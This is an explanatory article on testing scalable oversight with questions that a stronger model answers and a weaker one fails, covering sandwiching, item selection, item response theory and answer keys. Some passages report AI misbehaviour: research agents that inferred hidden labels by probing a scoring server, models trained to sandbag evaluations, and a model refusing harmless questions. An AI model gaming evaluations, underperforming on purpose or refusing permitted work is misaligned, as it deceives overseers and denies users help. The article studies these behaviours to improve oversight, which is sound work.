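# Testing AI oversight with questions that stronger models answer and weaker models fail

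## Why test oversight with questions that only the stronger model can answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. The term also covers proposed methods for solving it. The overseer may be a person or another AI model, and may provide labels, rewards used in training, or written critiques. Researchers most want to know whether these methods work on systems whose output no human expert can check, but nobody can score the results in that case. They therefore build small versions of the situation with existing models. One common way is to collect questions that a strong language model answers correctly and a weaker one gets wrong, make the weaker model the overseer, and compare the outcome with correct answers that the experimenters hold back.

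### The oversight problem

Developers steer today's language models largely through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. This depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes a million lines of code so complicated that no reviewer can tell whether it does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example and suggests that the problem may not stay theoretical for long if models keep improving at the current pace.

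An overseer who can't check an AI's work also can't tell whether a remedy has helped. Suppose a company gives its code reviewers an AI assistant that writes critiques, and the reviewers then approve 95% of the code with great confidence. The approval rate would be the same whether the code was sound or had flaws that both the reviewers and the assistant missed. Approval, confidence and agreement among reviewers all measure how convincing the work is. Measuring whether it is correct requires the right answer from another source, and there is no such source when the work is beyond what the overseer can check.

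So for a test to be informative, the overseer must not know the answer, the overseen system must be able to find it, and the experimenter must already know it.

### Sandwiching, with people and with models

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design of this kind, which she called sandwiching. It uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group has to get the model to do the task well without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end.

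*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental protocol. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge and skill but can't be relied on to apply it. In an inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then compare its behaviour with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They aim to find a method that makes the inner loop succeed the first time, without help from experts. The paper takes an example from Cotra, in which people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They can't consult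 clinicians or medical texts, since both would give them expert help.

The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without the expertise to specify or verify a piece of software steers a model as it writes the software's requirements document. The expert's only role is to assess the finished document.

Bowman and colleagues also introduced a shortcut that most later work relies on. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, researchers can use the answer key instead of experts. They can then measure progress but not how close it comes to the best attainable result, because they don't learn how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision.

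Once the experts are gone, the non-experts are the only people left in the experiment. In 2022 Sam Bowman proposed replacing them too, with a second language model that is too weak or too constrained to solve the task alone. He called this artificial sandwiching. In one of his examples, a small dialogue model judges a debate between two more capable models over exam questions. In another, a model that can take in only a short stretch of text has to question a long-context model about a long document.

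The gain is mostly speed. By Bowman's estimate, an experiment with human annotators usually takes several weeks to set up, while a new strategy for two models takes a few hours to run. Researchers can also use any task that some weakened model cannot solve, including tasks that most people find easy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the experts with fixed labels and the non-experts with weaker models, and gave cost and speed of iteration as the reason for using weaker models. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. A study of that size would be impractical with people; the human study by Bowman and colleagues had ten participants.

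Bowman conceded that using a weak model in place of a human overseer gives no practice in working with real people, or with the ways a model's aims and a person's can differ. The weak model must also be good enough to make a real attempt at overseeing.

### Separating items and the four outcomes

An item is a test question or task that a scorer can mark right or wrong. A separating item is one that a given strong model reliably answers correctly and a given weak model reliably fails.

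A cipher that OpenAI published is an example of a candidate question. The solver sees one worked example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and has to decode "oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz". Each pair of letters encodes the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For example, o is the 15th letter and y the 25th, so "oy" gives the 20th, which is t. The message reads "There are three Rs in strawberry", which anyone can check by hand. GPT-4o, the weaker model, split the string at its spaces and asked for further decoding rules. OpenAI published this attempt beside one by o1-preview to showcase the newer model's reasoning. O1-preview is an early version of the reasoning model that OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced.

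One attempt by each model is not enough to show that the cipher is a separating item. It would qualify if o1-preview decoded such strings nearly every time and GPT-4o nearly never. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why the word "reliably" in the definition matters. On its 544 prompts, which are easy for people, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a success required four correct tries on each of four closely related prompts, the same models averaged 85.8%. A strong model can thus answer an item correctly once and miss it on another try, and a weak model's single failure can be bad luck.

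In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) guarded against this by running each model ten times on every question. They kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate exceeded the smaller one's by at least 0.6, which left 115 questions for one pair of models and 106 for another. Their rule is looser than the definition above, because it allows a question that the larger model gets right in all ten runs and the smaller one in four, even though the smaller model is hardly unable to answer it.

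For any pair of models, every item falls into one of four cells.

| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | Both right: the overseer can check the answer unaided | Only strong right: the separating items |
| Strong model wrong | Only weak right: an overseer who defers to the strong model loses a correct answer | Neither right: neither model can supply the answer |

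Only the upper right cell reproduces the situation that worries people about advanced AI, where the system can answer a question that its overseer cannot. If most test questions fall in the "both right" cell, an overseer will score well with any method, even a useless one.

Overall accuracy is not enough to work out how many items are in the upper right cell, "only strong right". The difference between two models' accuracies equals the share of items in that cell minus the share in "only weak right", so the same difference can come from many different tables. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the 120 abstract puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Working alone, the stronger model solved 60.5% of them and the weaker 28.8%, or about 73 puzzles against 35. The "only strong right" cell could therefore hold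 anywhere from 38 puzzles, if the stronger model solved everything the weaker one did, to 73, if the two solved no puzzle in common. Finding the actual number requires item-by-item records.

The "only weak right" cell is small but not empty. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured it on BERT, an early family of language models. In a simple comparison of two sizes, the larger model was right where the smaller was wrong on 7% of items, and the reverse held on 4.5%. Most of this disagreement could have been noise, since two copies of the smaller model that differed only in the random seed of their final training disagreed on 8%. The researchers therefore trained 50 copies of each size and subtracted what chance would produce. On one dataset, the largest model was still worse than the smallest on at least about 4% of items, although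 its overall accuracy was ten points higher. Some of those items had wrong or disputable labels, but others were labelled correctly. An overseer who always defers to the stronger model will tend to get such items wrong.

### Three uses of separating items

Questions that only the stronger model can answer let researchers test whether help can bring a weak judge to the right answer. The judge is the weaker model that must decide which answer is correct. In debate, two strong models argue for different answers, while in consultancy, one strong model argues for a single answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's accuracy after such arguments with its accuracy when it answers alone. A question is useful for this comparison if the judge gets it wrong alone, which leaves room for improvement, and the strong model can solve it, which gives it correct information to pass on. Researchers must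 also make the strong model argue for wrong answers some of the time, since a judge whose adviser is always right could score perfectly by agreeing.

Weak-to-strong generalization concerns training. A weak model labels a set of items, a strong model trains on those labels, and the researchers look at whether the student outgrows its teacher. On the separating items the teacher's labels are wrong, so a student that merely copied would reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues saw reason to hope for better: a strong model has already acquired the relevant abilities from its original training, and the teacher need only draw them out. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR),

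PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy),

where the strong ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0. The denominator is the accuracy difference from the table, with the strong model taken at its ceiling. If few items separate the two models it comes close to zero, and the ratio then means little.

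The remaining use is detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model that could answer a question but chooses not to moves that question from the upper row of the table to the lower one, so its record looks more like a weaker model's. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) frames the task as distinguishing sandbagging from genuine incompetence, if possible by behaviour alone, for evaluators who have no access to the model's internals. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a method that clinicians have long used to detect feigned impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each will score about 25 by chance, so someone who scores 8 is very probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

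In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform, and a second team tried to identify those. The second team classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. The sandbaggers were harder to catch when they had been trained to imitate the outputs of an actual weaker model. Separating items, the questions that only the stronger model can answer, are useful for testing whether overseers can detect sandbagging because the strong model could hide its ability on them, and the weak model's honest failures show what real inability looks like.

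### Why the answers stay hidden

All of these experiments need an answer key that the overseer cannot see. An overseer with the key could ignore the debate, or correct the labels before the student saw them, so the experiment would no longer test supervision of a stronger system. The experimenter still needs the key to check whether answers are correct, and would otherwise have only approval rates and confidence to go on.

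Even partial disclosure of the answers makes the test less like real oversight. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them discover which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers acknowledged that this removed a major difficulty of real oversight, where people have to decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to trust.

Researchers can also leak answers to themselves. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the true labels many times while developing their methods, which risks favouring methods that suit those labels. To guard against this, they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

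Hiding the labels may not be enough to stop a resourceful model from finding them. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on improving weak-to-strong training (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They deleted every label from the agents' workspace and let them submit predictions to a remote server, which returned only a PGR score. For each of the five test items they were least certain about, the agents submitted both possible labels in turn, kept all their other predictions unchanged, and used the higher score to identify the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues concluded that any method found by such agents must also be tested on entirely separate datasets.

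In the sandbagging test, the experimenters must keep secret which models are underperforming, as well as the answer key. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbaggers so that a password in the prompt restored full performance. As proof that a model had the hidden ability, they required a gain of at least ten percentage points on some task. The detection team did not have the password, and between the two phases of the final game it received no feedback on how well it had done.

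## Selecting questions that reliably separate two models

To find questions that separate two models, researchers give a large pool of questions to a strong model and a weak one, keep those that only the strong model gets right, and run both models again on the questions they kept. The main difficulty is that some questions are kept by chance, because the weak model made a one-off mistake or the strong model made a lucky guess.

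### Choosing the pair and fixing the settings

The settings a model runs under can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the official test software, and 38.3% once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and work from a summary of the earlier session.

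The spread is even wider in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the benchmark. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. A puzzle that Astra fails at low effort on the standard setup is therefore not beyond the model. Researchers could still use low-effort Astra as a weak overseer, but they would have to keep the same effort level and setup when selecting the items and when running the oversight experiment. Otherwise the overseer might solve items it was supposed to fail.

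A model with a higher-tier name or price can be weaker than a lower-tier one on a given kind of question. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon answered their easy questions more consistently than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless questions.

A provider can also change the model behind a name without notice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models through an online service and later repeated part of the test. After two months, one model's answers to a truthfulness benchmark had changed on 33.6% of items, while ordinary variation would have explained changes on about 2%. Researchers who need the same weak model for several months are safer with one they can download and run themselves.

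### Collecting answers item by item

Leaderboards usually give one total score per model, and the four-cell table showed that totals don't identify which questions separate two models. To find those questions, researchers can run both models on a question pool or start from published records of individual answers.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* is one such record, a grid of 24 models by 191,727 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves. The grid is 11% full, so an item has results from fewer than three models on average. If the gaps were random, two given models would share about 2,300 items. Several of the models, including Llama 2 and o1-mini, are also old.

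Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) released a much larger collection with *Signal and Noise*, containing 900,000 benchmark results made up of 200 million individual instances. The results cover 30 benchmarks and open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they are more useful for finding a weak model than a current strong one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also published their item-level responses, all on safety benchmarks. Such records are good for narrowing down a pool, but researchers still need to run the chosen pair of models because the settings used to produce the records will rarely match the experiment's.

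Attempts marked only as "wrong" may have failed for different reasons. Of the failed attempts that Kelly and colleagues logged, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, and 2% hit the output limit before the model had given an answer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, hit that limit on 2% of its attempts, which affected 15% of the question groups. An overseer that hits the limit may well be able to answer the question, so the log should include the reason for each failure. The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

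### Difficulty and discrimination

Some questions separate two models far more dependably than others. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes this by treating each answer as a chance event that depends on both the test-taker and the question. In the two-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

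where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter b is the item's difficulty: a model with θ = b has an even chance of getting it right. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. Software estimates all these quantities from a table of right and wrong answers by many models. The usual scale puts the average ability at 0 and makes one unit a standard deviation.

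Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1, a weak model has ability θ = 0 and a strong one has θ = 2. If the item's discrimination is a = 2, the weak model's chance of success is σ(−2) = 0.12 and the strong model's is σ(2) = 0.88. If each model tries the item once, the chance that only the strong one is right is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. If a = 0.5, the chances of success are 0.38 and 0.62. This item separates the models poorly, since the weak model solves it more than a third of the time and the strong model misses it just as often. Yet with one attempt each, there is still a 39% chance that only the strong model is right.

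One pass over a pool therefore admits many poor items. If the pool holds equal numbers of poor and sharp items, about one poor item gets in for every two sharp ones. If the same pattern is required three times in a row, just under half of the sharp items get in, and about 6% of the poor ones.

Under this formula, when an item's difficulty is midway between the two models' abilities, each model's chance of answering correctly depends only on a multiplied by the gap in θ. An item with a = 2 gives two models 0.5 apart the same chances, 0.38 and 0.62, as an item with a = 0.5 gives two models 2 apart. Researchers who choose closely matched models will therefore have trouble finding items that reliably separate them, however well they write the questions.

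A related quantity, item information, measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability:

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is largest where P = 0.5, which happens when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty. At that point the information is 1 for an item with a = 2 and 0.0625 for one with a = 0.5, so it takes sixteen of the second kind to give as much information as one of the first. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. For a model near the items' difficulty, the standard error is about 0.2 with 25 items at a = 2 and about 0.8 with 25 items at a = 0.5.

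The useful items are most informative between the two models' abilities, at θ = 1 in the example. Items that are most informative about the weak model are a poor choice because it gets them right half the time. If the difficulty rises to the strong model's level, b = 2, the strong model fails half the time, and the probability that only the strong model is right drops from 77% to 49%, even with a = 2.

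Information can also help researchers find a suitable pair of models using few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model the most informative item for its current ability estimate, updated the estimate and repeated. On three of eight benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way predicted a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank as the number of items grew, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

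### Guessing and regression to the mean

The two-parameter model allows the chance of success to fall to zero on hard items, but on a multiple-choice question an AI can still answer correctly by guessing at random.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions with four options each. Both models know the answers to 500, only the strong model knows another 200, and neither knows the remaining 300. A model that doesn't know an answer guesses, and is right a quarter of the time. The researcher runs each model once and keeps the questions that only the strong model answered correctly.

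Of the 200 questions that only the strong model can answer without guessing, the weak model guesses 50 correctly, which leaves 150. Of the 300 that neither model can answer without guessing, the strong model guesses right and the weak model guesses wrong on about 56 (300 × 0.25 × 0.75). The researcher ends up with about 206 questions, more than a quarter of which were selected only because the strong model guessed correctly.

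The weak model scored 0% on those 206 questions and the strong model scored 100% because the researcher selected the questions that way. When both models answer them again without help, the weak model guesses on every question and scores 25%. The strong model answers the 150 questions it knows correctly and guesses a quarter of the other 56 correctly, for a score of 80%. This is regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are partly due to luck, so they tend to be less extreme when measured again.

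This selection effect can make an oversight method look more effective than it is. Suppose the weak model scored 0% on the chosen questions during selection but would score 25% on a fresh, unaided attempt. If it then judges a debate about each question and scores 40%, debate appears to have added 40 percentage points when it really added 15. Researchers should therefore run both models again after selection and use the weak model's new score as its unaided baseline. They should not use these new attempts to drop more questions, because that would make the new baseline as biased as the old one.

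More passes raise the share of true items in the set. If the researcher reshuffles the options each time and the guesses are independent, three passes keep about 84 of the 200 true items (200 × 0.75³) and 2 of the 300 false ones (300 × 0.1875³). But they discard the other 116 true items because the weak model guessed right on each at least once. The weak model also still scores 25% on the next attempt, since it is still guessing.

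A rule based on success rates discards fewer true items. Lin and Huang require a lead of at least 0.6 over ten runs, which would keep about 184 of the 200 true items in this invented pool and, on average, fewer than one false item. The weak model would average about 23% at selection, close to the 25% it scores afterwards. The drawback is that the rule requires ten runs of each model.

Treating the guesses as independent is a strong assumption. A model that tends to choose option B will keep getting a question right by luck when B is correct, unless the tester reshuffles the options. A model run at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose its most likely next word, mostly repeats its earlier answer, so ten runs may provide little more evidence than one.

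Even at that setting the results are not fully stable, and some of the instability comes from the scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model's grade typically changed between runs on 2.8% of items when a trained classifier graded the answers, and on 25% when answers passed only if they were similar enough to a reference text. If 25% of grades changed, with equal numbers changing in each direction, two runs of the same model on 1,000 questions would produce about 125 that appeared to separate a stronger model from a weaker one.

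A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can do something. Kelly and colleagues ran every model six times on each question. If a model gets five of the six right, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is only one in three. They grouped their questions into families of four close variants. The small model GPT-6 Luna was right on 75% of single tries. With four tries at each variant, or 16 per family, its chance of getting at least one right averaged 98.5%, and its chance of getting all 16 right averaged 25.6%. A researcher could conclude that GPT-6 Luna can do nearly everything on the test or about a quarter of it, depending on the measure used.

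Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Only the questions a model failed on every run are good evidence of what a weak overseer can't do.

Rerunning a question with identical wording doesn't show whether models fail because of that wording. In one family of four variants testing spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three variants together drew 11 failures. The checkers had found the logic consistent and the answers unambiguous. Something about that variant caused the failures, but a selection procedure that used only that variant would have recorded a general weakness in spatial reasoning. Retesting with a few reworded variants guards against this error but requires writing them.

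### Estimating discrimination from few models

With item response theory (IRT), researchers can estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from other models' answers. They can then select questions of intermediate difficulty that discriminate well before the chosen pair has answered any, so lucky guesses by the pair can't influence the selection. However, the estimates need many test-takers. Human testing often has thousands, while studies of language models rarely have more than a few hundred.

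With few models, parameter estimates can diverge to infinity. This happens to the slope a when an item splits the models perfectly, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails. A steeper curve always fits those answers better, so no finite value of a is best. In the extreme case of only two models, every item that only the stronger one solved looks like a perfect discriminator. Items that almost every model passes or fails cause the same problem for the difficulty b.

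Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much this matters. They randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model separately to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. They used AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests on which a refusal counts as the right answer. On average over ten random splits, the top items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. This is another case of regression to the mean, since the top items ranked high partly because of which models happened to be in the sample.

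The researchers addressed this with regularization, which adds to the fit a mild prior expectation that extreme values are unlikely. They used a log-normal prior for the discriminations and a normal prior for the item intercepts, which determine difficulty. Retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and most of the other estimates hardly changed. The loss was still a quarter to a third, so ranking items by estimated discrimination gives only a shortlist for the retest.

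A third parameter, c, can represent guessing by setting a minimum probability of a correct answer, so that P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four options and c = 0.25, the chance that only the strong model answers the sharp item from the earlier example correctly falls from 77% to about 60%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the extra parameter improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks by one standard criterion, and on none by a stricter one. But their benchmarks mostly score free-text answers, where guessing rarely succeeds. Guessing still matters for multiple-choice questions, even if a sample is too small to estimate c, and researchers could fix c at one over the number of options.

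The method also assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability. Across the eight safety benchmarks, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three factors accounted for 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. Pooling such questions would blend opposed tendencies into a single θ, so each fit should cover only one kind of task. The same fitted model can also flag suspicious patterns of answers as part of detecting sandbagging.

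### Having models write the questions

Existing benchmarks may contain few questions that separate a particular pair of models. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) has models write new ones for each other. In each of 50 rounds, every model writes a question and all the models answer it, including its writer. The prompt promises each model points for writing valid questions and for answering correctly, and encourages it to find questions that it can answer and its rivals can't.

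Each question asks what a short piece of code will output. Running the code gives the right answer, so no person or model has to judge it. The question-setter must also supply nine wrong options. A question counts only if its code runs without error and a similarity measure shows that it is not too close to the same model's earlier questions.

Gould and colleagues score a model on a question by asking it repeatedly, each time with the right answer and three wrong ones drawn from the nine, in random order. They stop when the standard deviation of the estimated success rate drops below 0.05, which takes about 100 samples for a model that is right half the time. This is far stricter than three passes, and it is practical because the questions are short.

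The models in the tournament wrote questions that separated one model from another, without any human author. Some of these questions favored the lower-ranked model. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one correctly every time, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked higher overall, never did. At first, three of the six models wrote questions that were too easy for themselves, and the other three wrote questions they couldn't answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 wrote harder questions for their rivals as the game went on.

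The method's weakness is that setters favour their own strengths. Gould and colleagues looked at the questions that each setter could itself answer more than 55% of the time. Claude Haiku 3.5 had none. Relative to their rivals, four of the other five models did best on their own questions, and the fifth came close. The filter explains part of this, because dropping the questions a setter fails raises its score on the rest. But a researcher who has the strong model write questions to separate it from the weak one would apply the same filter and get the same bias. The resulting set favours what the strong model does best compared with the weak one, so it exaggerates the difference between them on code questions in general.

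Having third parties write the questions is one way to reduce the bias. In another experiment, four weaker models wrote the questions, and two stronger ones, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, only answered. The questions still separated the two, and the ranking barely changed when the stronger models later wrote questions too. The question writers can therefore be weaker than both models being compared, because the computer supplies the answers. Changing the writers won't fix every problem, since they may all share a blind spot, and any model that can run code solves the questions trivially.

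### Stating the size of the gap

Accuracy difference is the most common measure of a capability gap, and it depends heavily on the questions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on three generations of its puzzles. They scored 98.5% and 89.0% on the oldest (a gap of 9.5 points), 93.8% and 61.3% on the next (32.5 points), and 97.7% and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 (95 points). Differences in setup may account for part of the widest gap, but IRT also predicts that the gap will vary with question difficulty. If discrimination is a = 2, two models with abilities of 0 and 2 differ by 76 points on items of difficulty 1 but by only 12 on items of difficulty −1.

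The size of the gap between two models also depends on the metric. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries had to succeed. When both models score near the top of the scale, a small difference in accuracy can also mean a large relative difference in errors. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate was 8.8%, four times GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2%.

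The accuracy difference on the selected items alone is very weak evidence that one model is stronger, because at the time of selection it is close to 100 points for any pair of models, including two of equal ability. Researchers should report the difference on the whole pool, before selection.

A difference in θ adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but its unit depends on which other models were included in the fit, and estimating it requires many models. Models with equal θ can also give different answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities couldn't be distinguished by a 40-item test on any benchmark, yet the two models in such a pair disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Many "only strong right" items can therefore appear even when neither model is stronger. An experiment in which one such model oversaw the other would have little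 to do with supervising a more capable system.

Elo ratings summarise head-to-head contests. A model rated d points higher should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of them. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings on 55 scene-building tasks of 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,204 for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 95% confidence intervals, 1,246 to 1,297 and 1,176 to 1,232, don't overlap, so the lead is probably real. But with a 67-point lead, the higher-rated model should win only about 60% of the time. Elo ratings also rank outputs against each other without showing whether the loser failed the task, so they can't be used to predict how many questions will separate two models.

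For items scored right or wrong, Elo and IRT are closely connected. In the two-parameter IRT model, when exactly one of two models answers an item correctly, the probability that it is the stronger one is σ(a(θ_strong − θ_weak)), which doesn't depend on the difficulty b. With a = 1 and a gap of 2, this is 88%, the same as an Elo lead of about 350 points. The ratio of items only the strong model gets right to items only the weak model gets right therefore measures the gap regardless of how hard the questions are, provided the items discriminate equally well. In the BERT comparison described earlier, that ratio was 7% to 4.5%, equivalent to under 80 Elo points. Computing it requires only item-by-item results for the two models, and it would be sensible to report it next to the plain accuracies.

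Any gap between the two models' scores also has to be large compared with the noise. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions from its training, again divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise correlated strongly (R = 0.79) with how well a benchmark's ranking of small models predicted its ranking of larger models trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with this. They also found subsets of benchmarks, some with fewer than half of the questions, that had a better ratio than the full set, so removing questions can make a benchmark better at telling models apart.

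### How quickly items expire

A question that separates one pair of models may not separate another, and new models arrive every few months. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced its interactive puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of them and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the official setup in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored far higher.

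| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | below 1% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted to OpenAI's models |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Adapted to OpenAI's models |

These scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so 7.8% doesn't mean that it solved 7.8% of the puzzles, but the trend is still clear. In March all the AI models failed, so the puzzles could not separate any two of them. By November the puzzles separated the best models from small ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 almost completely, but on the adapted setup they no longer separated the best models from each other. An item tends to move through the four-cell table over time, from "neither right" to "only strong right" to "both right", so it can be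 useful for a given weak model for just a few months.

Weak models can also catch up if enough engineering is built around them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

Scores on an old set of questions can rise even when models have not improved. Kelly and colleagues wrote their first questions in May and June 2026 and kept those that any of five current models failed at least once in four tries. By November the best models got nearly all of the final set right on a single try. But the rule for keeping questions was lenient. If all five models answered a question correctly 95% of the time, it would still have a 64% chance of being kept, because one failure in the 20 tries was enough. Even the same five models would have done well on such a question in a retest.

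Comparing models that were not used to select the questions can show how much of the gap is progress, because luck in the selection favours neither model. Neither Claude Fable 5.1 nor its successor, Fable 5.2, was used in the selection. On the measure that requires all 16 tries to succeed, Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

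## Establishing the right answers

If the answer key is wrong, a strong model that finds the true answer counts as having failed, and a judge who reaches the truth with the help of a debate counts as misled. Researchers therefore need ground truth, meaning right answers that they establish independently of the models under test. The most reliable source is a computer check, followed by agreement among experts, documents hidden from the overseer, and agreement among strong models, though for some questions nobody knows the answer.

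### Mechanical checks

Running a piece of code settles any question about its output, as in the SKATE tournament. Similarly, a game engine can check the answer to a puzzle, and a proof checker can check a mathematical proof. Once someone has written the check, each further item takes almost no extra work. The method covers tasks with exact rules, such as programming, calculation, games and formal mathematics.

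Some of these checks prove more than others. Running a program shows exactly what it outputs for one input, but it is harder to show that the program is correct, because tests cover only some inputs. A sorting function that passes fifty tests may still fail on an empty list. In chess, computers have solved every position with only a few pieces left, so the answers there are exact. Earlier in the game, even a very strong engine's evaluation is an estimate that could be wrong.

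A program can also compute the right answer to a question slightly different from the one in the text. *VeRA* (2026) generates new versions of competition mathematics problems and computes their answers by program. Experts audited 220 fresh items, 209 of them generated variants, and found no errors. When n independent items contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, or 1.4% for 209 items. But variants of one problem share an answer program, so a single bug could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the bound to 2.0%. When *VeRA* made the problems harder, the experts passed only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates at first, and another 454 after repairs.

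### Expert agreement and GPQA

Most questions in science, medicine and law have answers that cannot be checked mechanically. The usual substitute is to have experts solve a question without seeing the key, and then to check whether they reach the same answer.

In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues built GPQA, a benchmark of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a PhD wrote questions in their own field. A second expert in the field answered each question and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried the question with unrestricted web access, spending over half an hour on average. The experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. The non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

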